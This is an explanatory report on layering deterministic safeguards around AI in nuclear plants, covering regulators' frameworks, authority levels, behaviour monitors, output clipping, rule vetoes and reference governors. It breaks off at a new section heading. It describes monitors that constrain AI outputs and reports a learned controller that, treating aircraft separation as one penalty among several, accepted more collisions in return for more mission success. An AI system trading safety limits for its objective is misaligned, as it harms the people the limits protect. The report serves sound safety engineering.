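# Defence-in-depth for AI in nuclear plant operation: rule-based checks, physics models and secondary analysis

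## How nuclear plants layer their defences, and where AI is used today

Defence-in-depth means placing several independent layers of protection between a fault in a nuclear plant and a release of radiation, so that safety never depends on one layer alone. Engineers developed it for pumps, valves, relays and human operators, and it now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system might estimate the condition of a pump, flag a suspect sensor or recommend a change in power, and plant staff might act on a wrong answer. To guard against this, a fixed rule can block outputs outside set limits, and a calculation based on the laws of physics can expose implausible ones. Engineers can also base the decision on a conventional analysis and keep the AI result as a second opinion. These safeguards aim to let a plant use AI without depending on it for safety.

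The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) expect the industry's layered approaches to still apply to AI, so that safety does not depend wholly on any one part of an AI system's design, construction, maintenance or operation. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), offers principles but sets no requirements.

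### The reactor and its limits

Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Uranium fuel in the core heats water, the coolant, which pumps drive round a closed circuit at about 155 times atmospheric pressure to keep it liquid above 300 °C. The coolant flows through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and, through the tube walls, heats a second circuit of water, the feedwater. The feedwater is at lower pressure, so it boils. The steam turns a turbine, a condenser changes it back to water, and the feedwater pumps return it to the steam generators.

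Operators have to keep reactor power, fuel cooling and coolant pressure within limits. They regulate power with control rods and boron dissolved in the coolant, both of which absorb neutrons. Enough coolant must flow past the fuel to prevent a film of steam from forming on its surface, because steam insulates and the metal underneath would heat up very quickly. Pressure is controlled by the pressuriser, a tank with electric heaters and a cold-water spray. If pressure falls too far, the coolant boils in the core, and excess pressure strains the vessel and pipes.

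A reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat and cannot be switched off. This heat is 6 to 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and more than 1 per cent an hour later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, it starts at about 200 megawatts.

### Five levels, four barriers

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set out five levels of defence in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Each level deals with what the one before it failed to stop.

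| Level | Aim | Example in a pressurised water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Inspectors examine the welds of the reactor vessel and pipes |
| 2 | Detect a departure from normal operation and correct it | The control system lowers power after one feedwater pump stops |
| 3 | Keep a foreseen accident from becoming a severe one | Emergency pumps inject borated water after a pipe breaks |
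| 4 | Limit a severe accident and protect the containment | Catalytic devices remove hydrogen from the containment air |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Authorities evacuate residents and hand out iodine tablets |

Classifications differ on which level includes automatic reactor shutdown, known as a trip. The 1996 report lists protection systems under level 2, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association puts the reactor protection system under level 3. Anyone counting the independent layers behind an AI system needs to know which scheme the count follows.

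The levels are meant to protect a series of physical barriers. The ceramic fuel pellets retain most of the radioactive material, and a sealed metal tube, the cladding, surrounds them. The steel vessel and piping of the coolant circuit enclose the fuel rods, and a containment building encloses the circuit. These barriers are not fully independent. The steam generator tubes are part of the coolant circuit, but the steam on the other side of them flows out of the containment to the turbine, so a ruptured tube opens a path past both the circuit and the containment.

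### Redundancy, diversity, separation and classification

Redundancy means fitting more equipment than the task needs. A typical protection system has four channels for each important quantity, each with its own sensor, and trips the reactor when any two channels read past the limit. If each channel independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond, the probability that at least three fail, and so the system fails, is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million. Requiring two channels to agree also prevents a single faulty channel from shutting down the plant unnecessarily.

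That arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as the same software error in all four, would disable them all at once. The usual protection is diversity, which means that two pieces of equipment do the same job in different ways. For example, one emergency feedwater pump may have an electric motor and another a steam turbine, so that a loss of electricity stops only the first. Separation puts distance, fire walls and electrical isolation between channels, so that a fire in one cable room does not reach them all. The joint paper from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC puts simplicity alongside these principles. Engineers can analyse how a simple device fails, and the regulators suggest pairing AI with the simplest technology that can stop the AI's unknown failures from causing harm.

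A plant contains too much equipment to hold all of it to the highest standard, so engineers classify each item by its importance to safety. United States regulations define equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after design-basis accidents to keep the coolant circuit intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit radioactive releases. The International Electrotechnical Commission grades instrumentation functions more finely, from category A for those with a principal role in safety to category C for those with an indirect role.

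The class determines how much evidence the owner must produce. Software for the most important functions must meet dedicated standards, such as IEC 60880, on how engineers specify, write and verify it. The three regulators regard such standards as at least a starting point for AI, though the standards were not written for it. For an AI adviser in a control room, the regulators would expect the plant's owner to find the most applicable standards, identify where they do not fit, and cover the gaps with other measures, including conventional systems to which the standards fully apply.

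### Why control and protection stay apart

The control system continuously moves rods, valves and heaters in small steps to hold the plant at its desired operating point. The protection system may do nothing for months and then have to act within seconds. United States design criteria require the two to be separate enough that the protection system remains fully adequate if any single control component fails.

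If the control and protection systems share a sensor, a single fault can start an accident and disable part of the response to it. Suppose that one instrument measures the water level in a steam generator for both systems, and that it sticks at a high reading. The controller closes the feedwater valve to correct an excess that does not exist. The real level falls, but the protection channel connected to that instrument gives no trip signal because the reading is still high.

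If one of four channels fails, three good ones remain. Designers must also allow for an unrelated failure in one of those, which leaves two, just enough to trip the reactor. With three channels and a two-out-of-three vote, only one would be left, and the reactor would not trip. Designers therefore add a channel or keep the control system from following a single bad instrument. Where the control and protection systems share a measurement, isolation devices let the signal pass to the control side and stop electrical faults from travelling back.

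This separation makes it easier to introduce something new in the control system than in the protection system, which still limits the damage if the new component fails. Care is still needed, because each time a controller's mistake pushes the plant towards a limit, it places a demand on the protection system, and safety then depends on that system working.

### A loss of feedwater, level by level

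Good maintenance (level 1) should keep a plant's feedwater pumps from failing. If one pump stops and another keeps running, the control system reduces turbine and reactor power until the remaining flow is enough (level 2). If every main pump stops, the water level in the steam generators falls and the coolant gets hotter because it can no longer shed its heat. Once two of the four water-level channels cross the low limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods. The rods drop into the core within a few seconds, and auxiliary feedwater pumps start to carry away the decay heat (level 3 in the western European scheme).

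If those pumps also fail, operators can open relief valves on the pressuriser and inject cold water directly into the coolant circuit. If that does not work, the core eventually boils dry and melts, and the task becomes protecting the containment (level 4) and then the public (level 5).

Part of this happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor tripped within seconds. The emergency feedwater pumps started, but closed valves blocked their flow for eight minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). Meanwhile, a relief valve opened and failed to close, and coolant drained through it. Emergency injection began automatically, but the operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, wrongly concluded that the circuit was too full, and cut the injection back. About half the core melted,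 although the containment kept most of the radioactivity inside. An AI system that gives operators misleading information could cause harm in the same way, even if it cannot control any equipment.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Nuclear plants have used automation for decades. The regulators' paper uses "automation" only for systems that follow pre-defined rules, such as reactor protection. It defines AI as technologies that learn from data or experience to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence.

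The low-level trip follows a simple rule that releases the rods if two or more of four readings fall below the limit. Engineers can test each channel just above and just below its limit, then test the two-out-of-four vote with all 16 combinations of tripped and untripped channels.

A neural network, the commonest kind of learned model, has no such sentence behind it. It computes an output f(x; w) from a set of measurements x, using numerical weights w that may run from thousands to billions. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error over N examples as small as possible:

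(1/N) × Σ error(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for example i. The formula rewards a low average error on the examples, but it does not limit the error in any single case or on inputs that lie between or beyond the examples. Engineers train a model to recognise a failing pump because they cannot write down a complete rule for identifying one, so they also lack a complete rule to check the model against. The examples have to serve as the specification, and they contain few serious accidents.

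Exhaustive testing is impractical because there are too many input combinations. If a model takes 20 measurements as input and the range of each is divided into only ten steps, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about three million years to try them all. A conventional program with 20 inputs has just as many combinations, but engineers can see from its written structure which inputs interact and where the boundaries lie, so they can cover the combinations with a small number of well-chosen tests. They cannot get comparable guidance from the weights of a large network.

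A network with frozen weights normally returns the same output for the same input, but nobody can deduce from inspecting it what it will do with a new one. If a model keeps learning in service, earlier test results may no longer describe it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC concluded in 2024 that testing alone could not give significant assurance of the safety of most AI systems, and that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The lack of such a method is a problem in an industry that calculates the reliability of its pumps and relays. It leads the regulators to look for assurance in the surrounding design, where either the plant can tolerate the AI's failure or a more reliable and independent system deals with the consequences.

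### AI in operating plants in late 2026

American nuclear plants use AI mostly to work with documents. By October 2026, vendors had offered AI tools for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and operators had accepted them for most, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The leading products rely on large language models, which generate text from patterns in large amounts of writing. The products from the two suppliers in the report, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, give answers to people and have no part in running the plant.

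Atomic Canyon's first installation, announced in November 2024, was at Diablo Canyon in California. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described its purpose as helping workers navigate millions of pages of technical reports and regulations. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, the company opened a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to the whole US fleet. NIVA has two assistants, one that answers questions using regulatory and industry guidance and another that searches accounts of past plant events by meaning as well as by keyword (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

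Much of the public information about NIVA comes from its maker, and the launch report gives no error rate for its answers. Document search can also influence operating decisions. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a slide presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, lists "decision support" among the aims and warns that all the screenshots show unverified output. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot due before the end of 2026. If an engineer relies on such a tool to find the right precedent for a pump fault, its output affects a decision about the plant.

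AI is also used to sort defect reports. Plant staff record every problem in a condition report, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced employees then rank the reports by urgency. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* put the cost of this process at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and described a tool from Idaho National Laboratory, called MIRACLE, that automates part of it. Sorting errors affect level 1, because a report wrongly marked as trivial leaves a defect in place.

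Some applications go beyond text. The consultancy ScottMadden finds the strongest evidence of lasting value in physics-based tools. One example is software that optimises the reactor core, which has been used fleetwide for several operating cycles, with publicly documented fuel savings. ScottMadden also reports that computer vision has shortened weld imaging and inspection. These uses affect the plant's barriers more directly than text applications do. If an image model misses a crack in a coolant pipe, the protection system cannot detect it until the pipe leaks.

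None of these uses gives a learned model authority over a reactor's controls. Newer digital protection systems are not AI, because they run fixed logic in software that engineers can specify and test like any other deterministic layer. In January 2026, the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* news page reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had allowed Constellation to replace the analogue safety-related instrumentation at its two Limerick reactors with a digital system.

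Even so, a tool with no control authority can weaken the layers indirectly. The three regulators, who sort AI uses by autonomy and by the significance of failure, give the example of a model that studies turbine maintenance records and recommends dropping some tasks. Although the model deals with nothing classified as safety-related, less maintenance could cause more spurious turbine trips, and therefore more reactor trips and more demands on the protection system.

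Plans for the next generation of reactors go much further than present practice. Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA are working towards a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). In its strategy, the US Department of Energy aspires to less than 5 per cent human intervention in normal operation. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that the strategy amounted to a concerted move away from human oversight, which she called unheard of in other safety-critical fields. Her objection is to the department's plans for the future, as people still make the decisions that AI informs in the commercial fleet.

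## How much authority an AI output is given

Engineers have to decide what an AI system's output is allowed to do before they choose how to check it. A model that detects unusual vibration in a feedwater pump could show the finding to an operator, recommend running the pump more slowly, slow the pump itself within a narrow band, or stop the pump and rebalance the flow through the others. The model's error rate could be the same in all four cases, but a wrong answer can affect the plant more easily in each successive case.

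### From informing to acting

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK regulator, sorts the authority given to an AI output into four levels. At the lowest level, information, the AI system supplies facts and operators interpret them. At the advice level, it suggests an action, but a person must accept the suggestion before anything happens. Under limited control, the system can move a single actuator or change a parameter up to a preset limit, and an operator can step in. Under full autonomy, it plans sequences of actions across several connected systems with little oversight.

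The higher the level of authority, the harder it is to establish in advance what the AI will do. An operator can usually check a fact against another instrument or document. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary of the night's alarms can leave out the important one even if everything in it is true. Advice is harder still to check, because the operator has to judge the reasons for it as well as the facts.

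Limited control has the advantage that engineers can list the ways it can fail. A model that sets a single flow rate can set it too high, too low or unsteadily. Engineers still cannot predict which inputs will cause each failure, and Adelard warns that a little noise in the measurements may make the output swing even when the plant is steady. With full autonomy, nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions, let alone sort the safe ones from the unsafe, so a monitor can only react once the plant has entered an unsafe state. Adelard would confine full autonomy to uses with no safety significance and to settings where something external limits the harm, such as a robot working in an enclosed space. It advises the industry to develop assurance methods for the three lower levels first.

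One product can work at several levels of authority. A control-room assistant supplies information when it retrieves a procedure and gives advice when it proposes the next step. Its owner would need to justify each function separately, because reliable retrieval would be only weak evidence that the proposals are good.

### The regulators' four regions

How much an error matters depends on more than the AI's authority, so CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC chart AI uses by both the AI's autonomy and the significance of its failure. The table shows the chart's four regions, with an example of each.

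| | AI informs or recommends | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: an adviser in the control room | Region four: an algorithm that trips the reactor |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: a tool that finds trends in turbine maintenance records | Region two: an optimiser that trims the flow of condenser cooling water |

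Developers have the most freedom in region one. In region two, people have less time to correct a fault, and the owner has to keep the model from degrading as the plant changes. In region three, someone can verify an output before anyone acts on it, but an undetected error could be serious, so the regulators call for robust verification. In region four, verification may be technically possible but too slow to be useful, so either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the damage when it fails. The chart offers a way to think about risk but no method for measuring it.

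A maintenance tool's region depends on the equipment it covers. The regulators put tools that help maintain safety systems in region three, so a trend tool in region one would move to region three if its owner extended it from the turbine to the emergency diesel generators. An operator with many reactors would also have to consider common-cause failure, because the same tool could produce the same error at every site.

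The regulators discuss a control-room adviser but do not assign it to a region. Region three fits as long as operators have time to compare the advice with their instruments and procedures. After a sudden loss of feedwater, they may have very little time. If operators follow the adviser's suggestions without checking them, it is making the decisions, whatever its official role, and has the characteristics of region four.

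An optimiser chooses set-points, the target values that a controller tries to hold. An optimiser that trims the condenser's cooling water to gain a little electrical output belongs in region two if fixed limits prevent a poor setting from tripping the turbine. One that adjusts the temperature or pressure of the reactor coolant belongs in region four, where the regulators put AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. They add that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that an owner would find it very difficult to justify using AI.

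### Three ways to justify an AI component

One way to justify an AI component would be to show that it rarely fails. For conventional safety software, the UK nuclear industry relies on two lines of evidence. The developers show that they followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors then examine and test the software.

Adelard argues that good practice in AI development is still changing quickly, and that following it does not remove faults stage by stage, because nobody can trace a design decision through to the trained weights. Assessors can do little more than test the finished model from the outside. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot at present match the reliability of conventional software, so the owner has to justify the whole system, including the equipment and people around the AI. Adelard identifies three claims that can support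 this justification, and an owner may use different claims for different hazards of the same system.

#### The plant can tolerate the failure

The claim that an AI's output cannot affect a safety function is easiest to make if the AI has no safety function itself, or if it works alongside a safety system without being able to affect it, as a program that looks for patterns in recorded data might. The owner needs an analysis to support this claim, and it must cover indirect effects through people. If an engineer changes a test schedule because of the patterns, the AI has influenced the safety system.

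If the AI feeds into a safety-relevant function, the owner can still claim tolerance by showing that every possible output is safe. The plant can then operate normally whatever the output, so nobody has to judge whether a particular output is correct. The owner has to show the full range of possible outputs and what enforces that range, such as conventional software that caps a value or a physical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far.

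The owner also has to analyse combinations of values within that range. Suppose an optimiser may vary the reactor coolant's pressure and temperature, each within its own band. Lower pressure and higher temperature both bring the coolant closer to boiling, so together they could leave too little margin even if either would be acceptable alone.

Safety alone does not justify using the AI, since a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe. UK operators must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which broadly means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Adelard therefore expects the owner to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional component.

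#### Other components prevent the hazard

Here the owner accepts that the AI could cause a hazard and relies on a person, or on an automatic monitor with fixed limits and a fallback, to stop it. The evidence has to show that the person or monitor will detect a bad output and that the plant can reach a safe state in time.

Detecting a wrong AI output is difficult because engineers usually have no complete rule for the right answer, which is why they turned to AI. Some tasks avoid this difficulty because an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a conventional calculation might take too long to search every possible sequence of rod movements for a change in power, but could quickly test whether one proposed sequence stays within limits. An AI that proposes many bad sequences and one good one could be acceptable for this task if the check reliably identifies the good one.

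Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional system could take over a function that called for AI in the first place, so recovery would normally depend on an operator taking control. The owner then needs evidence about human performance, such as an analysis of each task and the time available for it. Adelard compares the operator to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to notice dangerous driving in time to stop the car. It also warns against making a person a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for an error they had little chance of catching.

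Adelard considers human involvement in all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for most nuclear uses. In more critical uses, the AI might act only on request and only on specified tasks. A plant could also start a new system this way and widen the system's authority later.

#### The benefits outweigh the risks

An owner who makes the last claim concedes that some risk remains and compares it with the risk the AI removes. The owner has to show what the AI improves, what happens when it fails, what people must do to recover, and that the remaining risk is tolerable in itself.

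CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. An AI-controlled machine that took over this work might damage the cabinet, but the regulators suggest that this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. The balance would change if someone had to enter a more dangerous area to recover the machine after a failure.

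A model that detects faults early can also do more harm than good. If it prevents two reactor trips a year but causes three through false alarms, the plant would have one more trip a year than before, and its protection system would face more demands.

This claim is the hardest to support with numbers, because comparing risks requires an estimate of how often the AI will fail, and the three regulators found no way to produce one. The claim is therefore strongest where even the worst failure would do little harm, and weakest where AI does something that no person or conventional system can do. The possible benefit in that case is large, but nobody can independently check whether the output is right.

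#### Applying the claims

The owner of a turbine maintenance tool can argue that the plant tolerates the tool's errors if engineers review the tasks it proposes to drop. A control-room adviser depends on operators to catch its mistakes, so its owner has to claim that they will. For an optimiser, error tolerance is enough if every permitted combination of settings is safe. Otherwise, the plant also needs monitors.

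An algorithm for reactor protection is the hardest of the four to justify. The most defensible arrangement would keep the conventional protection system and let the AI only request an earlier trip. If the AI missed a fault, the conventional channels would still respond. The owner would have to show that the AI could not block a conventional trip and that its false alarms did not cancel out the benefit.

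### What the first RegLab exercise found

Regulators and industry tried out this kind of reasoning in RegLab, a project of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, where regulators, companies and researchers work through a hypothetical use of a new technology before anyone applies to install it. A pilot in 2024 considered AI that defines plant maintenance autonomously and AI that writes safety documents. The main project runs from March 2025 to September 2027, according to *International Regulatory Sandbox*, a presentation by Sefta and Smeatham (2025) to the US regulator's AI workshop.

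The first full exercise concerned AI that monitors live data from many sensors for departures from normal behaviour. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 people from regulators, plant operators and technology companies met in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025. The participating organisations came from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

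The participants considered four purposes for the system: detecting faults early, managing changing risk across the plant, scheduling maintenance according to risk, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits. The same detector would have different authority in each. An early warning gives an engineer a reason to look at a pump. To justify operation closer to a limit, the owner would use the AI's assessment of the plant to argue for a smaller margin, so an error could leave the plant with less protection than anyone realised.

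The group wrote a mock case for the system covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material from being diverted to weapons). A real safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Participants examined the mock case over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

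Explainability, the ability to show why a model produced a particular output, was one of two main difficulties. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* records that participants wanted AI systems to give justifications that people could quantify and audit, but concluded that explainability alone was insufficient where the safety implications are high. For high-stakes decisions, they emphasised defence-in-depth. Nuclear News reports that this could include corroborating the AI's output with rule-based deterministic layers or physics models, or using it as a secondary analysis alongside conventional methods, but does not present any of these as a requirement.

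Adelard considers current AI technologies unable to give a meaningful explanation of why they produced an output, although simple models such as decision trees are easier to follow. If a model flagged a pump because the bearing temperature reading had risen, even an accurate explanation would not show whether the bearing was hot or the sensor was drifting. A second thermometer or a heat calculation could help settle the question. Explanations are still useful because they show the engineer which measurement to check.

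The other difficulty was data. The participants called for representative, well-governed datasets, and suggested independent verification of the data, records that let an auditor trace it, and tight limits that keep an AI system from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They also asked whether giving regulators access to live plant data might shift legal responsibility or change what regulators expect of the operator.

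The participants recommended working groups to develop good practice for verifying AI, setting practical limits on its use, and managing the remaining risk through defence-in-depth. They also proposed using the industry's long experience of human decisions in plant operation to help set expectations of AI. The exercise is evidence of what regulators and operators from seven countries could agree on. Because the application was hypothetical, the exercise did not test whether a physics model or a set of rules would have caught a real detector's mistakes.

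### The US gap assessment and the proposed microreactor rule

In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. It published the results in October 2024, finding the framework generally sufficient, though clarification or further guidance might help in some areas. The NRC describes the assessment as a foundation for later work on particular applications. Plant owners can use the existing framework to make a case for an AI application, but the finding does not mean that any application has passed review.

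Some developers attribute much more to the assessment. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, present an AI system built by their company, MSBAI, in which learned models generate proposed actions, fixed rules can block them and the final decision rests on validated physics. They write that, according to the assessment, physics-based models are expected in safety-significant roles, and that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". The NRC's own summary contains no such expectation. Later in the paper, Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that their sources range from a proposed rule to research literature and do not form a single certification regime. Their claim that regulators require this design is too strong, though the design itself may well be sound.

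In the same paper, Grosvenor and colleagues write that Part 57, a rule the NRC proposed in 2026 for microreactors (very small reactors), anticipates autonomous operation. That would not permit a learned model to run a reactor, because a plant can operate autonomously on fixed rules. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also noted in 2024 that autonomy may be possible without AI. The NRC's web page on its preparations for AI describes the gap assessment, its research and its international work, but does not mention Part 57.

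### Which documents bind anyone

None of these documents creates a legal duty for a plant that wants to use AI.

| Document | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US regulators (2024) | Shared principles | None. Its disclaimer rules out both requirements and guidance |
| Adelard's report (2026) | Research for the UK regulator | None |
| RegLab report (2026) | Findings from a hypothetical exercise | None |
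| US gap assessment (2024) | Review of existing rules and guides | None of its own. The regulations it reviewed remain binding |
| Part 57, as proposed (2026) | Proposed US rule | None until the NRC adopts a final rule |

Adelard describes its work as a research report. Sefta and Smeatham state that RegLab offers no short cut through existing regulatory processes, does not permanently change regulation, and does not give any technology a regulator's endorsement.

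Owners who add AI to a plant are bound by the same law as for any other change, such as a new valve. In the United States, an owner may modify a plant without prior approval only if the change meets set criteria, including that it cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents already analysed. In the United Kingdom, the duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable applies whether or not a system contains AI.

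The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still carry out their own assessments and reach different conclusions. In 2024 they also thought it unlikely that consensus standards for AI in the nuclear industry would be ready soon, which leaves developers with the existing nuclear standards for now.

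## Fixed limits, rules and fallback controllers

Existing nuclear standards apply in full to conventional software and hardware, so an owner can base most of the safety argument for an AI component on a deterministic layer around it. Four devices can provide such a layer.

| Device | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | The AI's number and two limits | The same number, or the nearer limit if the number lies outside them |
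| Veto | A proposed action, the plant's state and a set of rules | The same action, or a refusal |
| Reference governor | A requested set-point, the plant's state, the limits and a model of the plant's response | The set-point closest to the request that keeps the predicted response within the limits |
| Switch to a fallback | The AI's command, a conventional controller's command and the plant's state | One of the two commands |

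These devices support different claims on Adelard's list. A clip can support the claim that the plant tolerates every possible AI output. A veto or a switch supports the claim that another component prevents the hazard, so the veto or switch has to catch each dangerous output or plant state in time.

Suppose an AI sets the speed of a cooling-water pump, and every speed between 80 and 100 per cent is safe in all weathers. Clipping its output to that range is enough to keep the plant safe. If the owner wants to save electricity by allowing speeds down to 60 per cent in winter, the lower speeds are safe only when the river is cold enough. A device then has to compare the pump speed with the river temperature to catch unsafe combinations, and a faulty thermometer could make it miss one.

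A reference governor falls between these cases. It handles requests from an AI and from an operator in the same way, but it protects the plant only if its predictions are right.

### Clipping an output to a range

For an AI output a, a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the clip sends the plant the value

u = min(max(a, L), U)

With limits of 80 and 100 per cent, an output of 92 passes unchanged, 130 becomes 100, and 15 becomes 80. Engineers can test the clip just above and just below each limit, as they test a trip. The output format can also fix the range. Adelard gives the example of a component that can only produce 16-bit integers, which have 65,536 possible values. The owner still has to show that every value in the range is safe.

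A clip does nothing about how the output moves within the range. A pump speed that jumps between 80 and 100 per cent every second respects both limits and wears out the pump. Designers can add a limit on the rate of change:

|uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ R × Δt

Here uₖ is the value at time step k, Δt is the length of a step, and R is the maximum permitted rate of change. If R is 1 per cent per second, the pump needs at least 20 seconds to go from one end of its range to the other.

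Fixed limits also suit some plant conditions better than others. A steam generator needs roughly twice as much feedwater at full power as at half power. A single range wide enough for both would permit half the necessary flow at full power, which would start to dry out the steam generator. The limits therefore have to change with reactor power. This makes them depend on the power measurement, and a wrong reading can set the wrong limits.

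Missing outputs need separate treatment. If the AI program stops, the clip may keep sending the last value it received. Software may also represent a failed calculation with a special code meaning "not a number". Any test of whether that code is above or below a limit comes out false, so a carelessly written clip can let it through. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want the boundary around an AI system to include handling for such errors and exceptions. For a clip, that could mean a time limit on old values and a safe default.

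Adelard expects this approach to work only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems, because individually safe values can be unsafe in combination. Where it works, it also reduces the need for monitoring, since it limits what the AI can do.

### Blocking an action that breaks a rule

Nuclear plants have long used interlocks as vetoes. In many pressurised water reactors, for example, an interlock stops operators and the control system from withdrawing the control rods once the neutron flux gets too high, but still lets them insert the rods. A conventional program can apply the same idea to an AI system by checking each proposed action and the plant's state against a set of rules. It passes the action on only if no rule forbids it.

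Adelard calls a component that watches an AI's outputs in this way a behaviour monitor, and expects any system containing AI to have one. The simplest behaviour monitors check that an output is physically plausible or look for known kinds of failure. But nobody can list every way an AI component can fail, so a list of forbidden actions will miss some bad ones. For automated decisions, Adelard therefore suggests that the monitor may have to confine the system to an operational envelope known to be safe. In effect, the monitor then blocks any action that the rules do not explicitly allow.

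A series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a rule limits how much clean water an AI may add to the reactor coolant at one time, because diluting the boron raises the reactor's power. Ten additions just below the limit could have the same effect as one addition well above it, so the rule has to limit the total added over a period as well as each addition.

Blocking an action can also make matters worse. If a feedwater pump fails and the AI proposes to cut reactor power faster than a rule allows, blocking the cut leaves the reactor at full power with too little feedwater. Each rule therefore needs a defined next step after it blocks an action, such as a slower power cut, a switch to a conventional controller or an alarm.

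A veto has to be absolute to give this protection. Many learned controllers treat limits only as penalties, which they weigh against other goals. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose GURU system combines learned models with rules, simulated teams of aircraft using a controller that treated the distance between aircraft as one penalty among several. After further training, the share of missions that succeeded rose from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. They conclude that separation has to become a hard limit with an independent check. A reactor optimiser with only a penalty for high temperature could likewise accept a hotter core in return for more output.

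### Changing a request as little as possible

A veto can only accept or refuse, whereas a reference governor can grant part of a request. It sits above the plant's ordinary controllers and changes the set-point they receive. At each time step k, it sends them

vₖ = vₖ₋₁ + κₖ(rₖ − vₖ₋₁)

Here rₖ is the requested set-point, vₖ₋₁ is the current set-point, and κₖ is a number from 0 to 1. If κₖ is 0, the set-point does not change, and if it is 1, the set-point moves all the way to the requested value. For example, if a reactor is at 100 per cent power, the request is for 60 per cent and κₖ is 0.875, the new set-point is 100 + 0.875 × (60 − 100), or 65 per cent.

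The governor finds κ by prediction, in a cycle that it repeats at every step:

1. It measures or estimates the present state of the plant.
2. It takes a candidate set-point and assumes that the plant will hold it from now on.
3. It runs a model of the plant forward in time and compares each predicted output with the limits.
4. It chooses the largest κ for which no predicted output crosses a limit.

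The usual model is a pair of linear equations:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + Duₖ

The list x describes the plant's state, u holds the inputs, and y holds the quantities that have limits, such as temperatures. The matrices A, B, C and D contain fixed numbers that describe how the plant responds. The admissible region is the set of all combinations of state and constant set-point that pass the test.

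A governor of this kind can guarantee that the limits hold at all times, provided the plant starts inside the admissible region and any disturbances stay within the bounds that the designers assumed. The proof in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) relies on the governor having already checked the current set-point. If holding that set-point indefinitely was safe one step ago, it is still safe now, so κ = 0 is always available, even when no other value is.

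The method also assumes that the ordinary controllers already keep the plant stable. The version in *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) needs an accurate measurement of the plant's state as well. If a sensor drifted, the prediction would start from the wrong state, and the governor could let through a set-point that breaks a limit.

The guarantee can also fail when the model changes. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) examines governors that update their model while the plant runs, and finds that the old set-point may no longer be safe under the new model. Suppose a reactor is at 80 per cent power, the request is for 90 per cent, and only powers below 75 per cent are safe under the new model. The formula can produce only values from 80 to 90, none of which is safe. The governor's design would have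 to let it move the set-point away from the request. The same problem can arise if someone tightens a limit or a pump fails.

### Reference governors on simulated reactors

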